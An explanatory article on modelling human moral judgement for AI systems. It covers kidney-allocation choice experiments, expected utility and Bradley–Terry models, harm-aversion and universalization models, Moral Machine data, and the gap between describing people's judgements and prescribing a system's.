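# Combining decision theory and moral psychology in AI systems that weigh ethical considerations

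## What decision theory and moral psychology each contribute

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given its beliefs and values. Moral psychology studies how people come to judge that an act is right or wrong. Engineers have reason to draw on both when they build AI systems for choices with a moral side, such as the software that already helps match kidney donors with patients, or chatbots whose advice carries value judgements. Such a system has to compare options consistently, and decision theory provides methods for doing so. It also has to compare them on grounds that people would accept as morally relevant, and decision theory does little to identify those grounds.

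### The kidney task

Much of the research uses one simple task, in which a participant chooses which of two patients gets the only available kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) described each imaginary patient by eight features that might count for or against them: number of child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, the chance that the immune system rejects the organ, obesity, weekly working hours after the operation, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. More than 400 people completed at least three sessions of 60 pairs each.

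The list mixes medical and social facts, and people disagree about which of them should matter. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, presented a six-feature version to 20 members of the US public and interviewed them about their reasons. Fourteen of the 20 chose to give the kidney to Patient A in one pair, and 12 did in another. One interviewee wanted to place "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". Another objected that having dependents does not mean a patient will take care of the kidney.

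Real allocation is far more complicated because transplant services match many donors and patients at once. But the task isolates the moral comparison, and researchers can give it to machines as well as people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave it to several large language models.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options if and only if a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options. They are transitive if a person who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A. The numbers show only the order of the options, so scoring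 three patients 1, 2 and 300 describes the same ranking as scoring them 1, 2 and 3.

Decision theorists measure how far apart options are in utility by asking about gambles. Suppose an allocator prefers a transplant that adds 20 years of life to one that adds 10, and prefers 10 years to none. The theorists assign a utility of 0 to no added years and 1 to 20 years. They then ask what chance of 20 years, with no added years otherwise, the allocator would find just as good as 10 years for certain. If the answer is three in four, then 10 years has a utility of 0.75.

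With numbers of this richer kind it becomes possible to compare options whose results are uncertain. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, while patient B would gain 10 years for certain. A is ahead in expected years, 14 to 10, but for the allocator just described, B is ahead in expected utility, 0.75 to 0.70. The rankings differ because this allocator values the first ten years more than the next ten, a preference that expected utility theory neither requires nor rules out.

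### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry model

A utility function always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't always do so, and two people with the same facts may choose differently. A random utility model allows for this variation by adding random noise to each option's score. The person still picks the option with the higher score, but because the scores are partly random, the model gives a probability of choosing each option instead of a single answer.

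The idea has roots in psychology, and the economist Daniel McFadden turned it into a practical forecasting tool. McFadden recounts in Access Magazine that the official forecast for BART, the rail system then being built around San Francisco, was about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and forecast 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden concedes that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. A choice model can therefore predict well while misrepresenting how people choose, which is tolerable in transport planning but much less so when the model's weights are supposed to represent someone's values.

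For choices between pairs, the predominant random utility model is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference between their scores. In the kidney task each score is usually a weighted sum of features, where a weight is a number for how much a feature counts:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = S_A - S_B = \sum_F w_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

Solving for the probability gives:

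$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

In an invented case, the patients differ in only two ways. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, and each year has a weight of 0.1, which adds 1.0 to A's score. Patient B has 2 more dependents than A, and each has a weight of 0.4, which adds 0.8 to B's score. A's score is therefore 0.2 higher, and the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55. If B had 3 more dependents instead of 2, the difference would be −0.2 and the chance of choosing A would be about 0.45.

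Under these weights, one dependent offsets four years of life. Doubling both weights would leave this exchange rate unchanged but raise the chance of choosing A from 0.55 to 0.60. The ratio between the weights therefore describes how people trade one feature against another, while the weights' overall size describes how consistently people choose. The same formula can also produce the 0.55 figure in two morally quite different situations. One person may waver between A and B, or 55 people in 100 may firmly favour A while the rest just as firmly favour B.

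Researchers work backwards from choices to weights or scores. The usual method, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* sets out for students, is maximum likelihood, in which a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small illustration. Each patient has a strength, which is e raised to the power of their score, and their chance of being picked over another patient is their share of the two strengths combined. If people pick patient a over patient b 63 times in 100, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times, the best fit with a's strength fixed at 1.00 gives b a strength of 0.57 and c a strength of 0.40. The fitted model predicts 64, 71 and 59, because two free numbers cannot reproduce all three frequencies exactly.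 Only relative strengths matter, since multiplying all three by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged.

In the survey that Freedman and colleagues ran, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a strength of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission had a strength of 0.236. So people would choose the healthy patient about four times as often as the other. This does not mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important, because a tiny advantage that everybody notices can produce a lopsided vote. Freedman and colleagues warn against that inference.

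The model may also be wrong about people. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that standard practice takes the model's assumptions for granted, although real data may violate them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, cite decades of experiments in which people systematically violate the classical axioms of choice, including strong forms of transitivity.

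### Descriptive and normative claims

Fitting a model can establish only descriptive claims about how people judge, not normative claims about how they, or a system, ought to judge. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between the moral beliefs and behaviour that exist in the world and what is actually right and wrong.

Descriptive and normative claims are easy to confuse when a survey question contains the word "ought". Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and attributes that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times on the first list and 10 times on the second, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the count. "Most respondents think age ought to matter" is a descriptive claim about opinions. Surveying more people would not settle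 whether age ought to matter.

Expected utility theory is normative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. An allocator can be coherent whether they give each dependent a weight of 0.4 or no weight at all. They can also be coherent while counting a patient's race, which almost all of the 20 interviewees ruled out unprompted. A utility function turns weights into choices, but the weights have to come from somewhere else. The theory also does not describe how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) observes that typical individuals do not conform to it.

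Moral psychology can supply candidates for the weights and show where a sum of benefits leaves something out. The interviewees wanted to favour patients who would gain most, patients in urgent need, patients whose survival would help others, and patients likely to look after the organ. These preferences all concern consequences and fit expected utility fairly well. Many interviewees also held past misconduct against a patient, or refused on grounds of fairness to use features beyond a patient's control. Keswani and colleagues report that these judgments do not fit easily. Some philosophers would include them in a utility function anyway, while others doubt that this can be done without distortion.

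Psychological findings about how people make moral judgements don't settle how an AI system should behave. Many people penalise heavy drinkers, for example, but that doesn't establish whether a hospital's software should. Many theories of moral judgement are also too imprecise for a programmer to implement. Awad and colleagues complain that these theories exist only in words and predict little more than that people will choose X more often in one situation than in another.

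### From machine ethics to computational ethics

Attempts to program ethical decision-making go back at least to the mid-2000s, when the field of machine ethics took shape. Designers could work top-down, giving a computer a general ethical theory and the relevant facts, or bottom-up, letting it learn from examples.

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wanted a more general approach than writing separate rules for every application. Expected utility had given AI research a general framework, but they judged it insufficient by itself for moral decisions. They proposed combining game theory, the part of decision theory that deals with several interacting agents, with machine learning. Their main example is the trust game. Player 1 receives $100 and may give back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part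 and gives it to player 2, who may return some to player 1. If both care only about their own money, player 2 returns nothing, and player 1, foreseeing this, gives nothing. Real players generally give some money in both roles.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that adding some concern for others to each player's utility is not enough, because what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has already done. Keeping everything after an act of trust is a betrayal, which depends on the history of the game as well as the final payoffs. They point to a method that solves the game, adjusts the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again, so that player 2 comes to want player 1 to get back at least what player 1 gave.

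Game theory also misses some moral distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. If a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another, the standard game tree represents the two choices symmetrically. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as the passive one. Machine learning can complement this analysis. People label cases as right or wrong, and a program learns from features of those cases, which can include the result of the game-theoretic analysis. Where the learned model does better, it may reveal what the theory has missed.

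The paper also shows why the descriptive–normative distinction matters to an engineer. The wording of a dilemma, or even the order in which dilemmas appear, can change people's answers. A system meant to predict human judgements should reproduce those effects, while one meant to judge coherently should probably avoid them. Conitzer and colleagues leave both aims open, but a designer has to choose between them.

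Freedman and colleagues then used the learning approach to build a working algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They built eight patient profiles from the three attributes that survey respondents named most often, and asked 289 people to choose between the two profiles in each of the 28 possible pairs. They used these choices to estimate a weight for each profile, reflecting how strongly people favoured it. The algorithm used the weights only to break ties between matchings that gave the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations, both the old and the new algorithm matched about 62 percent of patient–donor pairs, but the new one matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference. They called the work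 a proof of concept and advised against using the weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons.

Awad and colleagues named this kind of work computational ethics and modelled it on David Marr's research on vision. Marr treated seeing as a process that turns one type of information into another, and aimed to describe that process exactly enough to program it. His approach led to machines that recognise objects and to a better understanding of human sight, and Awad and colleagues hope for both kinds of progress in ethics. The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking answers, because a biopsy can show whether a vision program was right to call a mole harmless, but no comparable test can show which of two patients should have received a kidney.

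Awad and colleagues propose a programme with two stages. In the "formalize" stage, researchers express moral principles and findings about moral judgement as algorithms, and work out how to balance conflicting values. In the "evaluate" stage, they compare the decisions that machines and people actually make with human judgements and normative standards. Suppose a kidney allocation algorithm favours patients in better general health, which seems reasonable. Testing it on varied inputs might show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more additional illnesses. The designers would then revise the rule and test it again, repeating the cycle until principles and judgements about cases agree. This process is a computational version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Awad and colleagues admit that the practical steps remain to be worked out, and that researchers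 may neglect ethical ideas that are hard to formalize.

Awad and colleagues had already cited work that expressed moral principles in formal logic. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds that computational ethics has focused on descriptive ethics, with comparatively little work on how to represent or evaluate normative ethics.

Building a system that combines the two disciplines takes several steps. Its designers choose a mathematical model of moral judgement, such as the weighted sum above, and decide whether years of life, dependents and past conduct belong on one scale at all. They collect people's judgements and check whether people give the same answer twice. They look for rules of thumb that a weighted sum would misrepresent, and try to separate what people value from the effects of inattention and bias. They then have to argue for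 a standard, because the fact that people make certain judgements doesn't establish that the system should follow them. The system must apply that standard with limited time and information, and someone must test how well it does so, including in cases unlike any that people judged. Mistakes in one step carry over into later ones. For example, if the designers leave waiting time off the list of features, the fitted weights will not reveal the omission.

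## Mathematical models of moral judgement

Psychologists have already fitted several formulas for moral judgement to people's answers, and designers who want such a formula can start from these. In most of them, as in the kidney model, the difference between two scores determines the probability of a choice. Depending on the model, the scores are based on amounts of money and pain, the kinds of people at risk, the number of others who would like to do the same thing, or a person's own estimate of who gains and who loses.

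### Money against electric shocks

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how people value a stranger's pain by letting them trade it for money. According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, 160 adults took part in anonymous pairs, each with a "decider" and a "receiver". The decider made 150 to 160 choices, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always kept the money, but the shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half. Afterwards the researchers carried out one of the choices, so any of them could have had real consequences.

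The model takes two inputs, the extra money (Δm) and the extra shocks (Δs) that come with the more painful option. A harm-aversion parameter, κ (kappa), sets the balance between them. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the simplest version:

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

$$P(\text{more painful option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta V}}$$

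β describes how consistently the person's choices follow the values, and κ has one value for the decider's own shocks and another for the receiver's. In the example above, the more painful option brings £5 more and 3 more shocks. A decider with a κ of 0.5 gives it a value of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 and will probably take it. With a κ of 0.7, the value is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6, and the decider will probably refuse. The two options tie at a κ of 0.625.

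Dividing κ by 1 − κ gives the most money, in dollars, that a person would give up to spare someone one shock. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) gave a kind imaginary character a κ of 0.8 and an unkind one a κ of 0.2. The kind character would therefore give up as much as $4 to prevent a shock, and the unkind one no more than $0.25.

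Deciders in the 2014 experiment gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the receiver. To add a shock, they wanted 30p if it was their own and 50p if it was the receiver's. They asked more to add a shock than they would pay to remove one. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) allows for this with a fuller model, in which a loss-aversion parameter, λ, multiplies any loss of money and any increase in shocks. This makes the price for adding a shock λ² times the price for removing one. If λ were 1.2, the ratio would be 1.44, which is between the 2014 ratios of 1.5 for the decider's own shocks and 1.25 for the receiver's.

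The fuller model correctly predicted 84 percent of choices in one of the 2015 studies and 85 percent in the other. κ was higher for strangers than for the deciders themselves, a pattern Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. This was surprising because most theories of empathy and social preference hold that people value others' welfare no more than their own. Researchers could also use the formula to distinguish two drug effects that a verbal account of "more" or "less" selfishness would not separate. The antidepressant citalopram raised the price of a shock to the decider from 35p to 60p and of a shock to someone else from 44p to 73p. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, did not significantly change either value of κ but narrowed the gap between them.

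κ measures only the rate at which people trade money against pain. A high κ for others could mean that deciders mind a stranger's pain more than their own, or that they value money less when they get it by hurting someone, and their choices alone can't distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues report that brain imaging favoured the second explanation, because in more hyperaltruistic people a region that responds to rewards reacted less to money earned by shocking others, while no region's response to pain showed a matching difference.

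The exchange rate also depends on the situation. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people the same kind of choice and found the usual gap between self and other when they could gain money, but not when they could avoid losing it. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated hyperaltruism but also found people reluctant to harm themselves for someone else's benefit. The 2014 participants, given the chance to donate to charity, gave only 20 percent of their winnings on average. A designer who read κ as a person's general level of concern for others would get quite different answers from these tasks.

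Making a choice is different from judging someone else's. In a later study that Yu and colleagues describe, people first made their own choices and then rated how blameworthy other people's choices were. Blame rose with the extra shocks and fell with the extra profit, so the two quantities had opposite effects in both tasks. Many people seem to regard a large enough profit as a partial excuse for causing pain.

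### The Moral Machine and group weights

The Moral Machine was a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Like someone allocating a kidney, visitors had nothing to gain from their choices. In each scenario, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups were pedestrians or passengers, drawn from 20 characters including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, and pedestrians might be crossing legally or illegally. Each session had 13 scenarios, and the site collected roughly 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries and territories.

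The Moral Machine experiment varied nine factors: staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, sex, fitness, social status, legality, age, the number of lives, and humans or pets. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) summarises the answers by measuring how much a character's chance of survival changes when one attribute changes. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that a positive value for age means a preference for sparing the young.

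These preferences vary between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the project's website on a scale where 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and 1 the strongest. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that no ranked country showed a weaker preference, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to group size.

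Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, wanted to infer the values of individuals as well as countries. They first translated the characters into more abstract features, so that an old woman counts as both female and old. Each person attaches a weight to each feature, and the weighted sums set the chance of swerving just as they do in the kidney model. What Kim and colleagues added is a second level, in which the weights of each person i come from a distribution that belongs to their group:

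$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The group's average weights, $w^g$, represent its norms. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ records how much members disagree about each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about one is evidence of how they value the other. Such models are called hierarchical Bayesian models because they start from expectations about the group and revise them for each person using that person's answers.

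Suppose a group is judging who should receive a kidney. Its members give each of a patient's dependents an average weight of 0.4, but one member's few answers alone suggest a weight of 1.0. If the uncertainty in that figure is as large as the normal spread within the group, the best estimate of the member's weight is halfway between the two, at 0.7. With four times as many answers pointing the same way, the estimate would be about 0.88.

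To test the model, Kim and colleagues used data from 10,000 people who had completed a session. They trained it on the first eight answers from between 4 and 128 people at a time and used it to predict each person's remaining five. Accuracy rose as they added people. A version that treated every person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to help predict another's. Two versions that used a single set of weights for everyone improved with more data but did worse than the full model.

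People have their own values and also share some with their society. Because the formula accounts for both, researchers can use it to learn something useful about a person from eight answers. It is less accurate for anyone with unusual views, whose estimated weights stay close to the group's until they have answered many questions. The estimates also depend on the choice of group, and in this test Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group.

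### What if everyone felt free to do it?

In the models described so far, only the features of the options matter to a choice. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied a kind of judgement that those features cannot fully explain. One person's vote almost never changes a national election, yet many people think it wrong not to vote, and they tend to explain this by asking what would happen if nobody voted. Levine and colleagues call this reasoning universalization.

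They tested it with stories about "threshold problems", in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one, 20 holidaymakers are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook. In one version of the story, nobody else is interested. In the other, all 19 others would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John knows in both versions that he will be the only user, so the consequences are the same. Yet 76 percent of participants found his act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44 percent did when everybody was.

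The model has two inputs: the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, $n_i$, and a function $U(n)$ for how well things go overall if n people do it. It compares a world in which nobody acts with one in which all the interested people do:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

The parameter τ sets how strongly that comparison affects the judgement, and β sets how strict people are when the two worlds are equally good. Suppose losing the fish lowers utility by 1. With τ at 1.39 and β at −1.15, the formula gives 0.76 when the interested people would do no harm and 0.44 when they would destroy the fishery. Because two adjustable parameters can match any two percentages, evidence for the model has to come from other comparisons.

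Levine and colleagues considered several other explanations for these judgements. If people judged by actual outcomes, the number of interested people would make no difference. If they pessimistically expected everyone interested to give in, John's act should look worst when that number is close to the threshold, and harmless far above it, where the fish would die out anyway. Participants might also have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm. To test this, the researchers wrote two versions of the scenario in which all the others abstained out of loyalty to traditional fishing. The versions differed only in whether there was a threshold. John's act was acceptable to 93 percent of participants without a threshold and to 51 percent with one.

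Writing the idea as a formula also required defining "everybody." If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong. The model avoids this problem by counting only the people who want to do the act. Another story helped show whose welfare counts. John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. Widespread use of the oil would kill the fish but wouldn't hurt his business. Even so, 71 percent of people accepted his using it when others were uninterested, compared with 42 percent when others were interested. People were considering everyone who used the lake, not just whether John's plan would defeat itself.

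The most demanding test varied the threshold at which harm began. One group read that the harm began after 4 users and was complete at 7, and another that it began after 10 and was complete at 13. Each person judged the act for six different numbers of interested people. Acceptance fell mostly at the threshold in both groups, and the same τ and β fitted both. But only 27 percent of participants changed their answers, while 55 percent always accepted John's act and 18 percent always rejected it. Levine and colleagues fitted the model to the 27 percent alone, after excluding half the original sample for failing control questions. The formula describes how some people judge such cases, and an average over all participants would describe almost no individual's judgements.

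*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, classifies universalization as a form of contractualist reasoning, because asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act resembles asking what everyone could agree to. Weighting features of John or his hook could not reproduce this kind of judgement, because it changes with how many other people want to do the same thing.

### When people accept queue-jumping

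Universalization also helps explain when people accept someone breaking an existing rule. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied a rule that nearly everyone knows, waiting your turn in a queue. They wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. The person who wants to jump the queue might be a customer who needs to replace a dropped spoon, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, or someone who simply wants a sandwich. After attention checks, 301 people remained, each of whom judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable in the scenarios for one location.

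The same people estimated the consequences for the queue-jumper, for the first, middle and last person in the queue, and for everybody in the queue combined, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They also estimated how people would fare if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue, and how often such a situation was likely to arise.

If people simply applied the rule against cutting in line, acceptance of cutting should be low in every scenario. If they applied it with a standard exception, such as allowing people to go to the front unless they want the main thing others are queuing for, acceptance should be high in some scenarios and low in the rest. The actual acceptance rates varied by degrees across scenarios. The estimate about everyone doing the same correlated more strongly with acceptance than any other estimate, including those of benefit or harm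 to particular people.

Psychologists often describe moral judgement as a combination of quick rule-following and slow calculation of consequences. Awad and colleagues studied when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. They argue that slow thinking takes two forms, one about outcomes and one about what people could agree to, and that either can lead someone to set a rule aside. For example, taking coffee from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against taking what isn't yours, but it may be fine if the colleague would gladly agree.

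One model of moral judgements about queue-jumping is a network of variables rather than a single equation. It extends the CP-net, a way of recording conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if we are having meat". Scenario variables, such as where the queue is and why someone jumps it, feed into evaluation variables, such as the effect on the last person in line. Both feed into the final preference for allowing or forbidding the act. A programmer can therefore represent both a quick judgement that goes straight from the scenario to the verdict and a slower one that goes through the evaluations.

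The data only partially support this structure. Each person answered yes or no, so a 60 percent acceptance rate could come from people who all weigh consequences or from people who follow different rigid rules. The correlation does not establish cause either, since someone who already disapproves of a queue-jumper may expect worse consequences. Whether people gave their estimates before or after their verdicts made no detectable difference to the verdicts in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already made such evaluations on their own, but the result would be the same if people ignored the estimates altogether.

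### Choices and response times

The time people take to answer provides information about their moral judgements beyond the answer itself. Kim and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the response times of 1,727 Moral Machine users in the United States and found that people took longer over scenarios in which the predicted chance of swerving was near one half. Oxford University also reports that the most altruistic participants in the shock experiment took longest when the shocks were for someone else.

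The drift-diffusion model explains choices and response times together. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two thresholds, one for each option. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate that depends on the difference in value, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold. If the thresholds are at a distance a on either side of the start, the drift rate is v and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

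$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the familiar one for choices, and it shows that choices reveal only the product of a and v. Someone with a weak preference who decides carefully (a = 1, v = 0.5) and someone with a strong preference who decides hastily (a = 0.5, v = 1) both choose the better option 73 percent of the time. But the careful person takes four times as long on average, 0.92 time units compared with 0.23. Response times could therefore be valuable in a kidney survey, because the weights are supposed to represent what people care about, not how hurried they were.

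Yu and colleagues used a drift diffusion model to study how peers influence choices that trade money against a stranger's pain. Their 68 participants made choices before and after watching a kind or a selfish peer. The researchers found that participants gave more weight to whatever mattered to the peer they had watched, which changed the drift. This effect is separate from simply copying the peer, which would move the starting point towards one option whatever the stakes.

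The drift-diffusion model also fits choices that don't involve morality. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) asked people either which of two pictures showed the worse moral violation or which covered more of the background. The model fitted both kinds of choice, with slower drift when the pictures were closer on the quality being judged, although the two kinds of conflict produced different brain activity. *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* (2015) predicts that, because the decision process is noisy, some generous acts by people who put themselves first are mistakes.

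### Finding what a model has missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes a systematic way to look for effects that a model omits because nobody has thought of them. They trained a neural network, which has almost no built-in assumptions about how people judge, on the same data as a simple model. Wherever the network predicted people's choices much better, the simple model was probably missing an effect.

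It might seem easier to look for the largest gaps between the simple model and the data themselves. The trouble is that the largest gaps are often noise. Let f be the true pattern, g the simple model, and y the data, which equal f plus noise with variance σ². Then

$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

so noise inflates every comparison with the data. A comparison with the network contains the network's own errors instead, and these shrink as the data grow. Once they contribute less than σ², the network is the better guide. Agrawal and colleagues could not observe that point directly, so they took it to be where the network began to predict better than the simple model.

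"Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization" compares a simple model of moral judgement with a neural network, using about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. One dilemma shows the danger of trusting the data. Of 649 people, 99.4 percent chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while between 11 and 26 percent made the corresponding choice in 44 very similar dilemmas. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a result among 649 independent answers, so something probably went wrong in collecting them. The simple model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent, and because these predictions were close, there was no reason to change the simple model.

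The starting model added up a value for each character, with one penalty for the side that the car must swerve to save and another for crossing illegally. Its worst real failures involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a pregnant woman and a cat. People saved the woman 78 percent of the time and the network predicted 80 percent, but the simple model predicted 41 percent, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seemed to follow a principle that humans come before animals, so the researchers added it to the model. They then compared the models again, found more gaps and added more principles, over four rounds.

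| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| After one round of additions | 76.0% |
| After four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matched the network, and a person can interpret every term in it. It improved on the starting model by only 1.2 percentage points, but an average over millions of dilemmas can hide large errors on particular dilemmas, such as the one with the woman and the cat. Errors of this kind would matter most in a deployed system.

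Searching for patterns this way can also turn up accidental ones, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in new experiments. In the first, people chose whether to save a dog or a human. In all 18 comparisons, they saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 percent lower than other humans. People apparently did not fully apply the principle that humans come first to criminals.

The second discovery was that people were more forgiving when only children were crossing illegally, perhaps because an adult should know better. In a model that sums the values of the people on each side, adding a woman to both sides changes nothing, so a girl against an old woman should give the same result as a girl and a woman against an old woman and a woman. People treated the two pairs differently when the girl's side was crossing illegally. The researchers' predictions held in three of the four comparisons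 where they expected a difference and seven of the eight where they expected none.

The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for someone participants were less inclined to save, such as a man rather than a woman. Participants then treated that person almost as they would someone crossing illegally. They gave more benefit of the doubt to people they preferred to save.

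The method needs a lot of data. In the earlier version, the network began to outperform the simple models at around 100,000 decisions. Most surveys of moral judgement are much smaller than that. The kidney survey by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues produced more than 72,000 answers, and a network might need fewer than 100,000 there because the survey had only eight features. The network can also detect only the effects of features that the researchers include. It can find that age and legality interact, but not that people care about a pedestrian's dependents, because no scenario mentioned them.

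### From explaining judgements to guiding a system

Psychologists built these models to explain how people judge. *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* says that such models help researchers find hidden components of moral decisions, predict behaviour better and connect psychology with neuroscience. Awad and colleagues state that their study of queues is descriptive. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad said the Moral Machine was also originally meant to be descriptive, although researchers have since proposed using its data to automate decisions.

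An AI system will face cases that no experiment included. Kim and colleagues predicted a person's last five answers from their first eight, but all 13 were about the same car. The price of a shock doesn't help a system choose between two patients. Universalization seems easier to apply to new cases because it can produce new rules, but someone first has to decide what the rule is about. Levine and colleagues point out that when John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle to test might be that anyone may use it, that anyone called John may, or that anyone may on 17 July. They also leave open how a person selects one way of judging over another, and a system would need a method for doing so.

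An AI system would need grounds for following some moral judgements and not others, and no model fitted to those judgements provides them. Researchers nevertheless use Moral Machine data as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's alignment by how far its nine Moral Machine preferences are from the human average. A language model can therefore score as less aligned because it gives less weight than people do to a pedestrian's fitness or high social status.

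The finding about criminals raises the same difficulty for the kidney task, where past violent crimes are one of the eight features. A more accurate model of public judgement would come closer to counting these crimes against a patient as much as people do, whether people do so because they have thought about what criminals deserve or because they fail to see them as fully human.

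## Whether moral considerations fit on one scale

A weighted sum turns years of life, dependents and past crimes into points on one scale, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of another. Many people's moral judgements fit such a scale surprisingly well. Other judgements don't, because people refuse certain trade-offs outright or care about the pattern across many decisions.

### What a single score assumes

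A designer who gives each patient one score assumes that the allocator's preferences are complete, which allows for ties but not for patients the allocator can't compare. A small improvement for one patient can distinguish the two cases. If two patients are tied, an extra month of life for one of them should settle the matter, so an allocator who is still just as torn did not consider them tied.

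Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Suppose an allocator picks A over B for the extra years of life, B over C for the dependents, and C over A for the time spent waiting. A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which no three numbers can satisfy. People do show circular preferences in some experiments, and Cousins and colleagues work from weaker axioms.

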